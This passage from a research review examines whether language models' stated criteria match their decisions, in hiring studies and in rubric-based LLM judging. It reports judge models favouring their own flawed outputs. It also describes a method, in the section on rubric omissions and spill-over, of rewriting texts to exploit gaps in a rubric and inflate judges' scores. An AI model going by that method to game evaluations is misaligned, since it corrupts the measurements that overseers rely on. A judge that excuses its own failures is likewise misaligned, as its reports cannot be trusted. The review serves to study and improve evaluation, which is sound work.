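A model may also hold others to a standard that it seems not to apply to itself. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to repeat an earlier experiment on people. Each model considered a man and a woman, one a pilot and the other a flight attendant, and estimated the chance that each was the pilot. It then updated its estimate after learning that one of them had spoken to air traffic control. Both models initially assumed that the man was more likely to be the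 pilot.

After some unrelated trivia, each model read about Person X. A man and a woman had each performed surgery, and Person X said the man was more likely to be a doctor. The model rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. People's median ratings had been 3 or 4, while GPT-4o's were all 2 and Claude's were all 1.

Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models condemned someone for the kind of statistical reasoning they had just used. But the low accuracy ratings are consistent with the models' other answers. In an earlier experiment with a doctor and a nurse, the models nearly always answered that no nurses perform surgery. If that is so, anyone who has performed surgery must be the doctor, and Person X is wrong to think that gender still matters. In the pilot task, the models' estimates also rose close to certainty once they were told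 who had spoken to air traffic control. The experiment does show that a model can rely on gender when it has no other information and then give the harshest possible rating to someone who relies on it after better evidence has arrived. A reader who saw only the second answer would misjudge how the model treats gender.

### How the question changes the gap

The measured gap between what models say and what they do can shrink or grow when researchers change only which answers the models may give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. The researchers got a stated ranking by asking each model which of two values mattered more, for many pairs, and a revealed ranking by having it choose what to do in 3,000 dilemmas where values conflicted. They then measured how well the two rankings agreed, again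 on a scale from −1 to 1.

When models had to pick a side every time, the agreement between their answers to general questions and their choices in dilemmas varied widely from model to model. Llama 3.1 405B scored about 0.2. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers to the general questions and built the ranking from the remaining answers, Llama's score rose to about 0.7, and most other models improved. But when they also allowed those answers in the dilemmas, agreement fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few firm choices remained.

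Forcing a model to rank values it has no firm view about produces noise, so allowing "depends" may give a truer picture of its values. But it also makes the test easier to pass, because the model can avoid comparisons where its words and choices would have conflicted. The models declined to choose in 48% to 100% of the general comparisons, so the test leaves out many of them. Similarly, a hiring panel that says the importance of education "depends on the candidate" may be honest, but nobody can then check its decision against its criteria.

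In the same study, Mahajan and colleagues tested criteria-first prompting fairly directly by putting each model's own stated ranking into the prompt before presenting the dilemmas. A few small models then followed their rankings more closely, but many models, including every Claude model, followed them less closely. Earlier research had found that such prompts raised agreement by about 23% with three values and only 4% with six, so sixteen values may be too many to apply at once. Models might follow a rubric with four criteria more closely. But the result counts against assuming that a model will act on its principles because they are in the prompt.

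### When the scores don't add up to the verdict

A judge model that has just scored two answers on five criteria has much less room for interpretation than general values allow. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) examined how well such scores explain the overall verdict. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a popular benchmark of 500 difficult questions from real users. In a single response, each of four judge models compared a pair of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion should count, and gave a verdict.

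The researchers then looked for weights that would reproduce the verdicts:

oᵢ = β₀ + Σ βⱼfᵢⱼ + εᵢ

Here oᵢ is the overall verdict on comparison i, fᵢⱼ is the score on criterion j, and εᵢ is the part of the verdict the scores don't explain. They also tried a more flexible formula in which criteria could interact, and kept whichever formula fitted better. The table shows the share of variation in verdicts that remained unexplained. The ranges cover two sets of answers.

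| Judge | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | not applicable |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% | not applicable |
| QwQ-32B | 60.0–60.6% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 87.4–90.5% | 70.8% |

This test is lenient in one respect, because the verdicts only have to fit some fixed set of weights, not the weights the judge announced. For DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning off, almost no fixed set of weights could account for the verdicts.

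The test is too strict in another respect. The prompt told judges to consider which criteria mattered for the subject, so a good judge might weight correctness heavily for a mathematics question and style heavily for a poem. Fitting one set of weights to both would make that judge's verdicts look erratic. Some of the unexplained variation may also be error, such as verdicts that the software could not read and recorded as ties. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) uses the same measure and calls the unexplained part "implicit bias", a stronger claim than the figures support.

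Feuer and colleagues also found that scores on most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93. The five scores therefore contain little more information than one, apparently because the judges based them all on a single overall impression. With correlations this high, regression cannot reliably identify which criteria influenced the verdict.

The benchmark's published rankings hide the mismatch between scores and verdicts because they convert the verdicts into Elo ratings, which estimate each model's strength from its wins and losses. After that conversion, the criteria explained almost 100% of the differences between the ranked models. Using software to calculate the verdict from the scores, as the Open Rubric System does, avoids the mismatch, but it doesn't make the criteria distinct if all five scores reflect the same overall impression.

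### Predicting what a decision will turn on

Stating criteria in advance is useful partly because it tells people what to find out before they decide. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether models can identify these questions before deciding. They define a crux as a factual question whose answer could change a model's conclusion, and which the model answers differently when it works through the same decision several times. For example, the meaning of a rival's bankruptcy is a crux if a model sometimes treats it as a warning and sometimes ignores it, but whether an airline has enough cash is not a crux if the model always assumes that it does.

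The decisions were forecasts, all made before anyone knew the result. The researchers had models predict the winners of 59 games in an American college basketball tournament, with nine separate forecasts per game. They also collected about 30 forecasts for each of 15 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, on subjects from geopolitics to technology. They then looked for cruxes in three ways:

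- they asked a model in advance which facts the forecasts would disagree about;
- they had a model read one finished forecast and list its cruxes;
- they had a model compare the finished forecasts two at a time and list the facts on which each pair took different sides.

The third method served as the standard for the other two. For basketball, the model that made the advance predictions was given the same scouting reports as the forecasters, so it already had the details of the case. For Metaculus, it was given only the question, which is closer to pre-commitment.

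In the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one advance prediction was that free throws might be decisive. The forecasts actually disagreed about, among other things, whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in a game ten days earlier.

To compare the lists fairly, Reber and colleagues took up to 25 cruxes from each and had another model judge which ones meant the same thing. Two cruxes matched if settling one would also settle the other. After software had grouped the matches, the researchers counted the share of groups that contained cruxes from both lists. This share depends on the size of the groups, since a group of one can never be mixed. They therefore shuffled the labels that showed which list each crux came from, and counted again. With 25 cruxes in each list, a group of c cruxes is mixed by chance with probability

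1 − 2 × C(25, c) / C(50, c)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. For a group of two, this is 51%.

| How the cruxes were found | Forecasts | Groups with cruxes from both lists | Expected after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted in advance | Basketball | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Predicted in advance | Metaculus | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Read from one forecast | Basketball | 18.8% | 25.1% |
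| Read from one forecast | Metaculus | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The advance predictions matched the forecasts' cruxes less often than shuffled labels did in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 Metaculus questions. Shuffling shows the match rate to expect if both lists came from the same pool of questions, so a result far below it means that the lists were about different things, not that the model would have done better by guessing. When the researchers split the cruxes from the basketball forecasts into two halves, the halves overlapped with each other 3.4 times as much as the forecasts' cruxes overlapped with the advance predictions.

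Reber and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. The gap was as large in the 29 games where the forecasts disagreed about the winner. It remained under stricter and looser definitions of a match, and in three other families of models. The advance predictions were often vaguer than the real cruxes, so the researchers asked for more specific predictions. That reduced the gap from 24.7 to 16.4 percentage points, but only because fewer matches were then expected by chance. The actual overlap stayed at about 17%.

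A model was also barely better at predicting the cruxes of its own forecasts than the cruxes of another model's forecasts. People in the study by Morris and colleagues knew more about their own choices than observers did, but these models had little or no such advantage.

Reading a single forecast came closer to the standard, but in basketball it recovered only 28.6% of the cruxes. A person who checks one chain of thought can see its assumptions but can't tell which of them would differ the next time.

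The experiment is better evidence about disputed facts than about weights. Suppose all nine forecasts treat rebounding as the most important part of a game and agree on which team rebounds better. A model that names rebounding in advance is right about what decides the forecast, but it gets no credit because the forecasts don't disagree about rebounding. A hiring panel could likewise be right that street experience will count most and still disagree about whether one candidate's commendation was deserved.

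The method also counts every crux equally, whether it would have reversed the forecast or barely moved it. Most of the forecasters were small models. On Metaculus, the advance predictions came from a different model, which did not have the forecaster's search results. When the researchers drew a second sample of these predictions, the Metaculus gap changed by about ten points. A more direct test would change a fact that a model had named in advance and measure how far its forecast moved.

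## Explicit criteria and bias in hiring by language models

Hiring allows the closest comparison with the human experiments, because researchers can give a language model the same résumé under different names. Uhlmann and Cohen asked people how much each qualification mattered for a police chief, but no published study seems to have asked language models to rate the importance of criteria before or after learning an applicant's gender or race.

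The experiment would be easy to run. A researcher could show a model two finalists, ask how much street experience and education matter for the job, then swap the names and ask again in a new conversation. In other conversations, the model would rate the criteria before seeing the files. The model would not remember its earlier ratings, so the researcher could compare its answers directly. Existing studies instead use the model's decisions to infer how much weight it gives each criterion.

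### Weights that vary with the applicant

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, had 29 models choose between pairs of candidates for 177 occupations, with 70,800 pairs per model. Each résumé had known levels of education, experience and skill, and stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. Simplified to gender alone, their test for unequal weights is

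ln(P(i) / P(j)) = β(gᵢ − gⱼ) + Σ δₖ(xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ) + Σ γₖ(gᵢxᵢₖ − gⱼxⱼₖ)

P(i) is the probability of choosing candidate i, xᵢₖ is that candidate's level of qualification k, and g is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The weight on qualification k is δₖ for men and δₖ + γₖ for women, so γₖ is zero if the model gives it the same weight for both.

Models trained to follow instructions gave general skills and work experience more weight when the candidate was a woman or Black. Overall, they would choose a woman over an otherwise identical man about 53% of the time, a Black candidate over a white one 52% of the time, and a disabled candidate over a non-disabled one 48% of the time. Models without that training showed much smaller effects, but qualifications also had little influence on their choices.

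This resembles constructed criteria, but someone who constructs criteria gives more weight to a favourite's strengths and less to the favourite's weaknesses. A larger weight on women's skills makes a woman's weak skills count for more too. Wang and colleagues also found that models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates an extra penalty when the résumé listed no work experience. The model may also take the same credential as a sign of greater ability in a woman, which could make γₖ positive even if it treats the skill as equally important for everyone. Uhlmann and Cohen could separate these explanations because they asked people for importance ratings.

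*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* found that weights can also vary when a model has almost no overall preference between groups. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 172,800 pairings of freelancers and projects. It penalised women more than men for lacking experience in the client's industry or charging less than the client had offered, but less than men for having too few years of experience. It penalised men with Arabic names less for inexperience but more for having no reputation on the platform. These differences were small. Inexperience lowered a candidate's score by about 2.25 points out of 10, and an Arabic name reduced that penalty by 0.07, which could change the winner only in a very close contest.

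A model can also invent a criterion when it has no basis for a choice. In an example from *Acmite* (2026), a model continued a story in which a man and a woman had received identical scores at every stage of an interview. It wrote that the woman had shown exceptional creativity and the man strong analytical skills, and that the committee chose the woman for her innovative approach. Inventing details is normal when continuing a story, so this doesn't show that the model would do the same when screening real applicants.

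### Whom the models favour

Recent models often favour the groups that human employers have tended to reject. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026), 18 models rated applicants for jobs, credit and rental housing. In hiring, the models rated women 0.37 points higher than men on average, and Black applicants 1.14 points higher than white applicants. The human studies that Wang and colleagues use for comparison found that Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants.

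Studies have reached different conclusions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences in hiring rates by race or gender. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave some racial groups lower scores. The impact ratios, which compare groups' success rates, were about 0.77, below the 0.8 that US regulators treat as a warning sign. However, the paper promotes a specialised alternative, Match Score, and impact ratios can reflect differences between applicants as well as bias.

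Telling a model to be fair can worsen a gender imbalance in hiring. Across the models in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men. With one of the prompts meant to reduce bias, LLaMA 13B was up to three times as likely to hire women.

### Scoring each criterion separately

An employer could instead change the procedure, so that the model scores each criterion separately and software or a fixed rule combines the scores. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, tested this on a bias related to applicants' attitudes toward AI rather than their race or gender. They wrote four versions of the opening paragraph for each of 566 real résumés and kept the qualifications the same. One version expressed trust in AI, one stressed checking its output and keeping people in charge,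 one mentioned using AI without taking a position, and one didn't mention AI.

Seven models compared these versions in pairs, in both orders. All seven preferred every other version to the sceptical one, and all preferred résumés that expressed trust in AI to those that didn't mention it. Some familiarity with AI may be useful in many jobs, but the preference for mentioning it also appeared for chefs and fitness workers. The models disagreed about whether trusting AI was better than using it without comment.

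Mao and colleagues then had GPT-4o score skills, impact and professionalism separately, and the average of the three scores decided the winner. The model also recorded the candidate's attitude to AI in a separate field, which did not count toward the average. The table shows wins minus losses as a percentage of all comparisons, so 0 means no preference. If there are no ties, 81 means winning about 91 of 100 comparisons.

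| Preference measured | One overall choice | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts AI, over no mention | 81.1 | 13.6 |
| Uses AI without comment, over no mention | 81.3 | 50.0 |
| Trusts AI, over uses it without comment | 36.6 | −11.3 |
| Trusts AI, over sceptical | 80.7 | 54.2 |
| Uses AI without comment, over sceptical | 79.2 | 78.1 |
| No mention, over sceptical | 12.9 | 63.1 |

Separate scoring removed most of the advantage that candidates who trusted AI had over those who didn't mention it, but greatly increased the disadvantage of sceptical candidates relative to that same group. The average size of the preferences, ignoring their direction, fell from 62 to 45, so the method reduced the bias by about a quarter in this one model.

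Some of the remaining bias may come from ties. The two résumés had the same qualifications, so their average scores should often have been equal. The model then had to break the tie using evidence relevant to the job, which was close to making an overall choice again. It could also still see the opening paragraph, which could affect all three scores.

Telling GPT-4o to ignore attitudes to AI, unless those attitudes showed relevant competence, had a similar side effect. Its preference for candidates who trusted AI over those who didn't mention it fell from 81.1 to 4.4, but its preference for candidates who didn't mention AI over those who were sceptical of it rose from 12.9 to 81.6.

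The sceptical paragraph may have been relevant, because checking an AI system's work can be part of a job. Mao and colleagues suggest that separating attitude from merit may have led the model to discount real evidence of this ability. In a second experiment, they had GPT-4o play company boards with different attitudes to AI. The sceptical boards approved 14.9% of flawed proposals and the AI-trusting boards 86.5%, although both approved 97.5% of sound ones. This shows why an employer might treat scepticism as relevant, but not that sceptical applicants would make better managers, because the board members were following instructions to be sceptical or trusting.

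### Adding and removing qualifications

A fair procedure is of little use if the model's judgments don't change when a candidate lacks a required skill. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested whether four open models responded to changes in a candidate's qualifications. For each of 14 jobs, they wrote a résumé with all the required qualifications and no others, then made versions with one, two or three required qualifications removed or one, two or three preferred ones added. Each model judged every résumé 20 times in each format.

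The table shows how many of 14 jobs had an average judgment that moved in the right direction after three changes. The first number in each cell is for removing required qualifications, and the second is for adding preferred ones.

| Model | Shortlist or reject | Grade from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12, 4 | 14, 10 | 14, 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11, 0 | 13, 4 | 14, 14 |
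| MiniMax-M3 | 5, 2 | 10, 3 | 13, 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2, 0 | 10, 2 | 14, 9 |

Numerical scores responded most often and shortlisting decisions least often. The comparison somewhat favours numerical scores, because any change in the right direction counted, so a score that changed at random would pass about half the time. Shortlisting decisions also had little room to respond to additions, since a candidate who already meets every requirement should be shortlisted anyway.

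Removing required qualifications is the more revealing test. When Roy and colleagues removed three of them, MiniMax's average score for a software engineer fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted the candidate every time. An employer who saw only the decision wouldn't know that the score had fallen.

The models also completed a rubric, marking each qualification as present, absent or unclear. They reliably spotted added qualifications, but the share of removed ones they detected ranged from 26% for MiniMax to 87% for DeepSeek. A model may assume that an experienced engineer knows databases even if the résumé no longer mentions them. A rubric doesn't prevent such mistakes, but it makes them easier to find because a person can check each entry against the résumé.

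Listing the required qualifications didn't settle how much each one counted. When Roy and colleagues used regression to estimate the effect of removing each qualification, the effects of the required ones differed significantly in 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model. For the software engineer, removing database experience lowered the score by 19.6 points with GPT-OSS but only 3.9 with Nemotron. Removing experience with automated testing lowered the score by 3.7 points with GPT-OSS and slightly raised it with DeepSeek. Employers using the same job description with different models would therefore apply different weights.

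Asking for a direct comparison created another problem, because the order of the résumés affected the choice. All four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and Nemotron and DeepSeek chose it less than half the time when it came first.

### Equal weights and an irrelevant candidate

Even weights stated in the prompt can leave room for irrelevant influences. In a 2024 study of two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tested the decoy effect that Simonson had found in students. The prompt named two qualifications for a job and said in capital letters that they were equally important. For a nursing job, the candidates were:

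| | Clinical decision-making | Patient care | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 3 years | 6 years | 4.5 |
| Candidate B | 6 years | 3 years | 4.5 |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years | 3.5 |

The decoy is worse than A on both qualifications but better than B on patient care. Adding it made the models more likely to choose A. Valkanova and Yordanov found this effect for all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and for five with GPT-4, after averaging over every order of the candidates. A warning that explained the effect and gave an example didn't significantly reduce it.

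With equal weights, A and B tie, so either choice follows the stated rule and passes the say-do test. The models fail the invariance test, however, because the decoy influenced their choice. To test whether a decoy can override stated weights, researchers would need to give B a small lead and see whether the models still switch to A. Both models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so current models that add up the scores first may do better.

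With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the candidate it resembled only when both had the same gender. Gender could therefore affect the result even though the two qualifications were supposed to decide it.

### Bias in the job posting

Job postings state criteria before anyone applies, so they are a form of pre-commitment. But their wording can affect men and women differently. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six small open models rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Half of the 40 postings used assertive words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and the rest used cooperative ones such as "supportive". The candidates' profiles differed only in gender.

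| | Assertive posting | Cooperative posting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 6.72 | 7.53 | 0.82 |
| Men | 6.85 | 7.11 | 0.26 |

The difference was significant for women but not for men. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty for women from assertive language. However, women scored only 0.13 points below men on the assertive postings and 0.42 points above them on the cooperative ones. The result could equally be an advantage for women from cooperative language, and there were no neutral postings to distinguish the two explanations.

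The assertive and cooperative postings also advertised different jobs, with titles such as "Regional Director" for the former and "Patient Care Coordinator" for the latter. The difference for women remained when the models were given only the descriptions, and neither gender's scores differed significantly when the models were given only the titles. But a description still shows the kind of work, so the models may have been reacting to stereotypes about sales and care work as well as to the tone.

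A second experiment on race avoided this problem by pairing postings with the same title. One posting in each pair welcomed underrepresented groups, and the other asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style. The cultural-fit wording lowered scores for every group, by 2.20 points for Black candidates and 1.00 for white candidates. Yet white candidates had the lowest average under both wordings. They averaged 7.16 with the inclusive wording and 6.16 with the cultural-fit wording, compared with 8.45 and 6.25 for Black candidates. The cultural-fit wording mostly removed an advantage that the inclusive wording had given other groups.

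These models were matching jobs to people, as a recruitment agency might, and may respond differently when they screen applicants for one job. If the effect also occurs in screening, an employer could set its criteria before seeing any applicant, apply them consistently and still treat men and women differently.

### What written recommendations leave out

A model's explanation for recommending someone won't necessarily show the effect of the person's name. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five mostly older models matched versions of 2,484 résumés. The models estimated a salary and, in a separate request, wrote a recommendation of up to three sentences. They did both tasks in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert trained in fairness. In both roles, every model gave the men's versions higher average salary estimates, by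 0.98% to 2.82%. The hiring studies found a preference for women instead, so the direction of bias can depend on what the model has to produce.

The recommendations used more adjectives about warmth for women and usually more about assertiveness for men. But the researchers had put such words into the résumés, calling women "empathetic" and men "decisive", for example. To find out what caused the differences, they took 300 résumés and combined each kind of wording with both a man's and a woman's name, title and pronouns.

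The table shows the results for the ordinary recruiter. The salary columns give the increase from using a man's name line or male-typed wording, and the warmth columns give the change in the share of adjectives that express warmth, in percentage points. An asterisk marks non-significant results.

| Model | Salary, man's name line | Salary, male-typed wording | Warmth, man's name line | Warmth, male-typed wording |
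|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +0.04* | −0.33* |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41%* | +1.03% | +0.64* | −3.59 |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | −0.35* | −1.60 |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +0.23* | −5.29 |

A line giving a man's name raised the salary estimate in three of the four models but did not significantly affect the warmth of the recommendations in any of them. The differences in the recommendations came mostly from the résumé's wording, partly because the models repeated its adjectives. When Keita and colleagues removed those adjectives from the recommendations, only Mistral's difference in warmth remained significant.

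Someone reading the recommendations for signs of bias would therefore learn more about how the résumés were written than about the effect of the names. This isn't direct evidence of rationalization, because the models didn't see their salary estimates when they wrote the recommendations and weren't explaining those estimates. A better test would ask the models for a salary and their reasons for it together.

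### Hiding the applicant's identity

Software can remove an applicant's name, pronouns and stated race from a file so that a model reaches its verdict without seeing them. This protects both the weights given to the criteria and the applicant's scores on them. Uhlmann and Cohen's pre-commitment procedure protected only the weights, because people learned the applicant's gender before the verdict.

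Hiding gender would also have removed the gender difference that Kitahara and Yamaguchi found. Their male and female candidates had identical profiles, and the models ran at temperature 0, so without the stated gender, a man and a woman would have had the same prompt and should have received the same score for each posting. In a related test, models played job seekers and rated their own interest in a posting. Language about cultural fit lowered interest by 1.60 points when the job seeker was Black, 0.68 when the job seeker was white and 0.73 when the prompt didn't specify a race. Hiding race thus removes the difference between groups, but the language still lowers interest.

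Real résumés contain other clues. In the experiment by Keita and colleagues, the name line accounted for between 32% and 59% of the salary gap in the cases where its effect was detectable. Removing that line would leave the rest of the gap, because the gendered wording would remain. Memberships can also reveal an applicant's background, and a model may respond to them even if it isn't told the applicant's race. Software could delete these too, but deleting a leadership role in a professional society for Black engineers would also remove a qualification.

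Wang and colleagues point out that US disability law emphasises reasonable accommodation as well as equal treatment, so an employer may have to learn about a disability at some point. The employer could still withhold that information from the model when it scores qualifications.

No published study seems to have compared hiding identity with stating criteria on the same applicants. A useful test would give models full and redacted versions of the same files, with and without fixed weights for the criteria.

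Hiding candidates' identities doesn't remove influences unrelated to identity. A decoy can still make another candidate look better, and an applicant can still gain by praising AI. An employer could delete the opening paragraph to remove such praise, but it would also lose any evidence there that the applicant knows how to check an AI system's work.

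## How rubrics leave bias in place or add to it

Deleting an applicant's name keeps a model from reacting to it. Hiding the author is harder when a language model wrote the text, because a judge model may favour its own writing even if the prompt doesn't name a writer. This self-preference and several other faults can persist even when the rubric is made of yes-or-no questions and the judge never has to say which answer it likes better.

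### Judges that favour their own work

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models write answers and judge one another's. In two of their three tests, software can check every criterion. One test uses instructions such as "no commas". The other uses programming problems, where each criterion is whether the program passes a particular hidden test. The researchers could therefore count false passes, which are criteria that an answer failed but the judge marked as met. They then calculated

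self-preference ratio = O(J, J) / average of O(J, G)

O(J, G) is the share of model G's failures that judge J marks as passes. A judge that passes 9% of its own failures and an average of 6% of the failures of models from other families has a ratio of 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient with all models has a ratio of 1.

On the programming problems, eight of the twelve judges had ratios significantly above 1. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, so it gave few wrong verdicts despite its high ratio. On the instruction-following test, eleven ratios were above 1, but only two significantly so.

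Strong models may make subtler mistakes that any judge would miss. To check this, Pombal and colleagues compared answers that were about equally hard for all twelve judges. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three difficulty groups that contained GPT-5 failures. But a model with no preference for its own work could also have a high ratio. If it misreads a programming problem, it will write a program that fits the misreading, and it may misread the problem again when it judges the program.

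The third test, HealthBench, uses human-written criteria for medical chatbots, and many of them require judgment. After adjusting for each judge's usual strictness, GPT-5 favored its own answers by more than 4 points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B favored its own by nearly 11. The Llama judges showed no such preference. No correct verdicts were available, so Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five other judges. A judge that correctly gave credit where the others didn't would therefore look biased. Self-preference was stronger for criteria that deduct points for a fault, and for subjects such as communication and emergency referrals.

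Replacing a single judge with a majority vote of five models from different developers reduced self-preference on the instruction-following test but didn't eliminate it. More reasoning effort didn't reduce it. Dropping the criteria judges disagreed on also helped, but this may remove the criteria that most need careful judgment.

### The order of scores and criteria

The order in which a rubric lists its scores can also change which score a judge chooses. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open models as judges on four collections of summaries, stories and chatbot answers. Their rubric listed five scores, each with a description. They presented the list in ten orders, with every score appearing twice in every position, so a judge influenced only by the descriptions would choose each position 20% of the time.

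On the summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose all positions about equally often. In five of the six judges, the bias was stronger with two options than with three.

The order of the criteria also affected scores. When a judge scored several criteria in one response, moving a criterion up or down the list significantly changed its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The largest change was 0.80 points on a five-point scale. A developer who lists accuracy first and style last may get different scores from one who does the reverse, even if neither meant the order to matter.

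These shifts can change which answer wins. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each question, first by their scores under the usual score order and then by their average scores over ten orders. The top answer changed for 15% to 41% of questions, depending on the judge and the collection. Some of those changes probably come from ties, since four answers scored in whole numbers from 1 to 5 will often tie for first place. An average with decimals breaks the tie without contradicting the original scores.

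Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging over several orders was more reliable, and random orders worked as well as balanced ones. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with human scores that ten gave, and five gave 87%. Judges with little initial bias gained little, because averaging reduces this bias but doesn't otherwise improve their judgment.

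### What the rubric leaves out, and scores that spread

A judge with a list of criteria may overlook whatever the list omits. It may also let a high score on one criterion raise the others, which psychologists call a halo effect. Feuer and colleagues found very high correlations between criteria, which suggests that this effect can be severe. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, tried to produce both faults deliberately. They had a language model rewrite texts to exploit a gap in the rubric or the overlap between its criteria, without changing the texts' meaning. The table shows how often a piece of creative writing gained at least half a point.

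| Judge | Unaltered text | Rewritten to exploit an omission | Rewritten to exploit spill-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 15% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15% | 27% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 15% | 22% |
| QwQ-32B | 19% | 29% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8% | 18% | 34% |

Scores sometimes rose even when the text was unchanged, so the first column has to be subtracted from the others. After this subtraction, exploiting an omission added 8 to 12 percentage points and exploiting spill-over added 14 to 26. The two reasoning models, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, were the most vulnerable to spill-over. However, Li and colleagues had no human ratings of the rewritten texts, some of which may have been better written than the originals.

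For role-play dialogues, the judges used a more precise procedure, scoring each aspect separately and deducting points for specific faults. Exploiting an omission then barely changed the scores given by the three models without a reasoning stage, but it still added 12 to 15 points to those given by the two reasoning models. Precise deductions may close some gaps, but evidently not for every judge.

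These results show that people can exploit a rubric, but not that a judge would do better without one. Li and colleagues tested that separately on 1,056 pairs of answers where the better answer was known. On ordinary pairs, adding a rubric changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.3 points. When the worse answer had been rewritten to exploit the rubric, adding the rubric lowered accuracy for all six judges, but by 0.1 to 2.2 points. The consistent direction suggests a real effect, though each change is small enough to be chance.

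### One criterion at a time or all at once

Spill-over might be avoided by asking about each criterion in a separate request. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared this with asking about all the criteria in one request, using three low-cost models that were current in September 2026: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models gave 5,003 verdicts on nine collections of texts that people had already rated, including chemistry answers, medical chatbot replies and essays by learners of English.

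Accuracy was usually about the same whether the rubric was judged all at once or in separate requests. Only two of the 27 combinations of judge and collection showed a difference that remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Both were on the learners' essays, where judging the whole rubric at once raised Luna's accuracy from 14.1% to 20.0% and Gemini's from 29.8% to 35.9%. Separate requests raised accuracy by about 5 points for Luna on long answers to everyday questions and for Gemini on chatbot replies, but these differences could be due to chance.

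Individual verdicts were less stable than these averages. Changing the procedure changed 24.3% of Luna's verdicts, 22.6% of DeepSeek's and 11.6% of Gemini's. When Rao and Callison-Burch repeated identical whole-rubric requests for a tenth of the texts, 13.8%, 12.1% and 7.4% of verdicts changed, respectively. About half of the differences between the procedures may therefore be ordinary inconsistency.

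Judging each criterion separately took 4.9 times as many requests as judging them all together but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because the judges write an explanation for every criterion either way.

The comparison doesn't settle whether separate requests reduce spill-over, because it measured agreement with human ratings, and people show halo effects too. If the people who rated an essay let its good grammar raise their score for vocabulary, a judge that makes the same mistake will look more accurate. This could explain part of the advantage of scoring the whole rubric in one request on the essays, where each text had six scores.

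Asking about criteria separately can also introduce new errors. Pombal and colleagues found that it slightly increased self-preference, and suggest that a narrow question makes it easier for a judge to excuse failures in its own output. Li and colleagues gave judges role-play dialogues with up to 20 known faults. Judges that considered every aspect together never reported more than about 15. Judging one aspect at a time removed that limit, but led judges to report one or two faults even in dialogues that had none.

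### One rubric, three scores

Even expert judges who apply a rubric carefully can reach very different verdicts. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 judge models graded the same 15 answers to a practice exam. Each examiner and model also received the questions, the official answers and the grading regulation.

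Part of one question was whether a supplier could demand payment from a company for refrigerators. Three candidates correctly concluded that it could, but they cited only the general rule and not the exception protecting people who deal with a company in good faith, which the official answer treats as decisive. Under the regulation, a correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 if the reasoning is "unusable", 5 or 6 if it is "acceptable" and 7 or 8 if it is "good". The regulation doesn't specify which label applies when a candidate leaves out the decisive exception.

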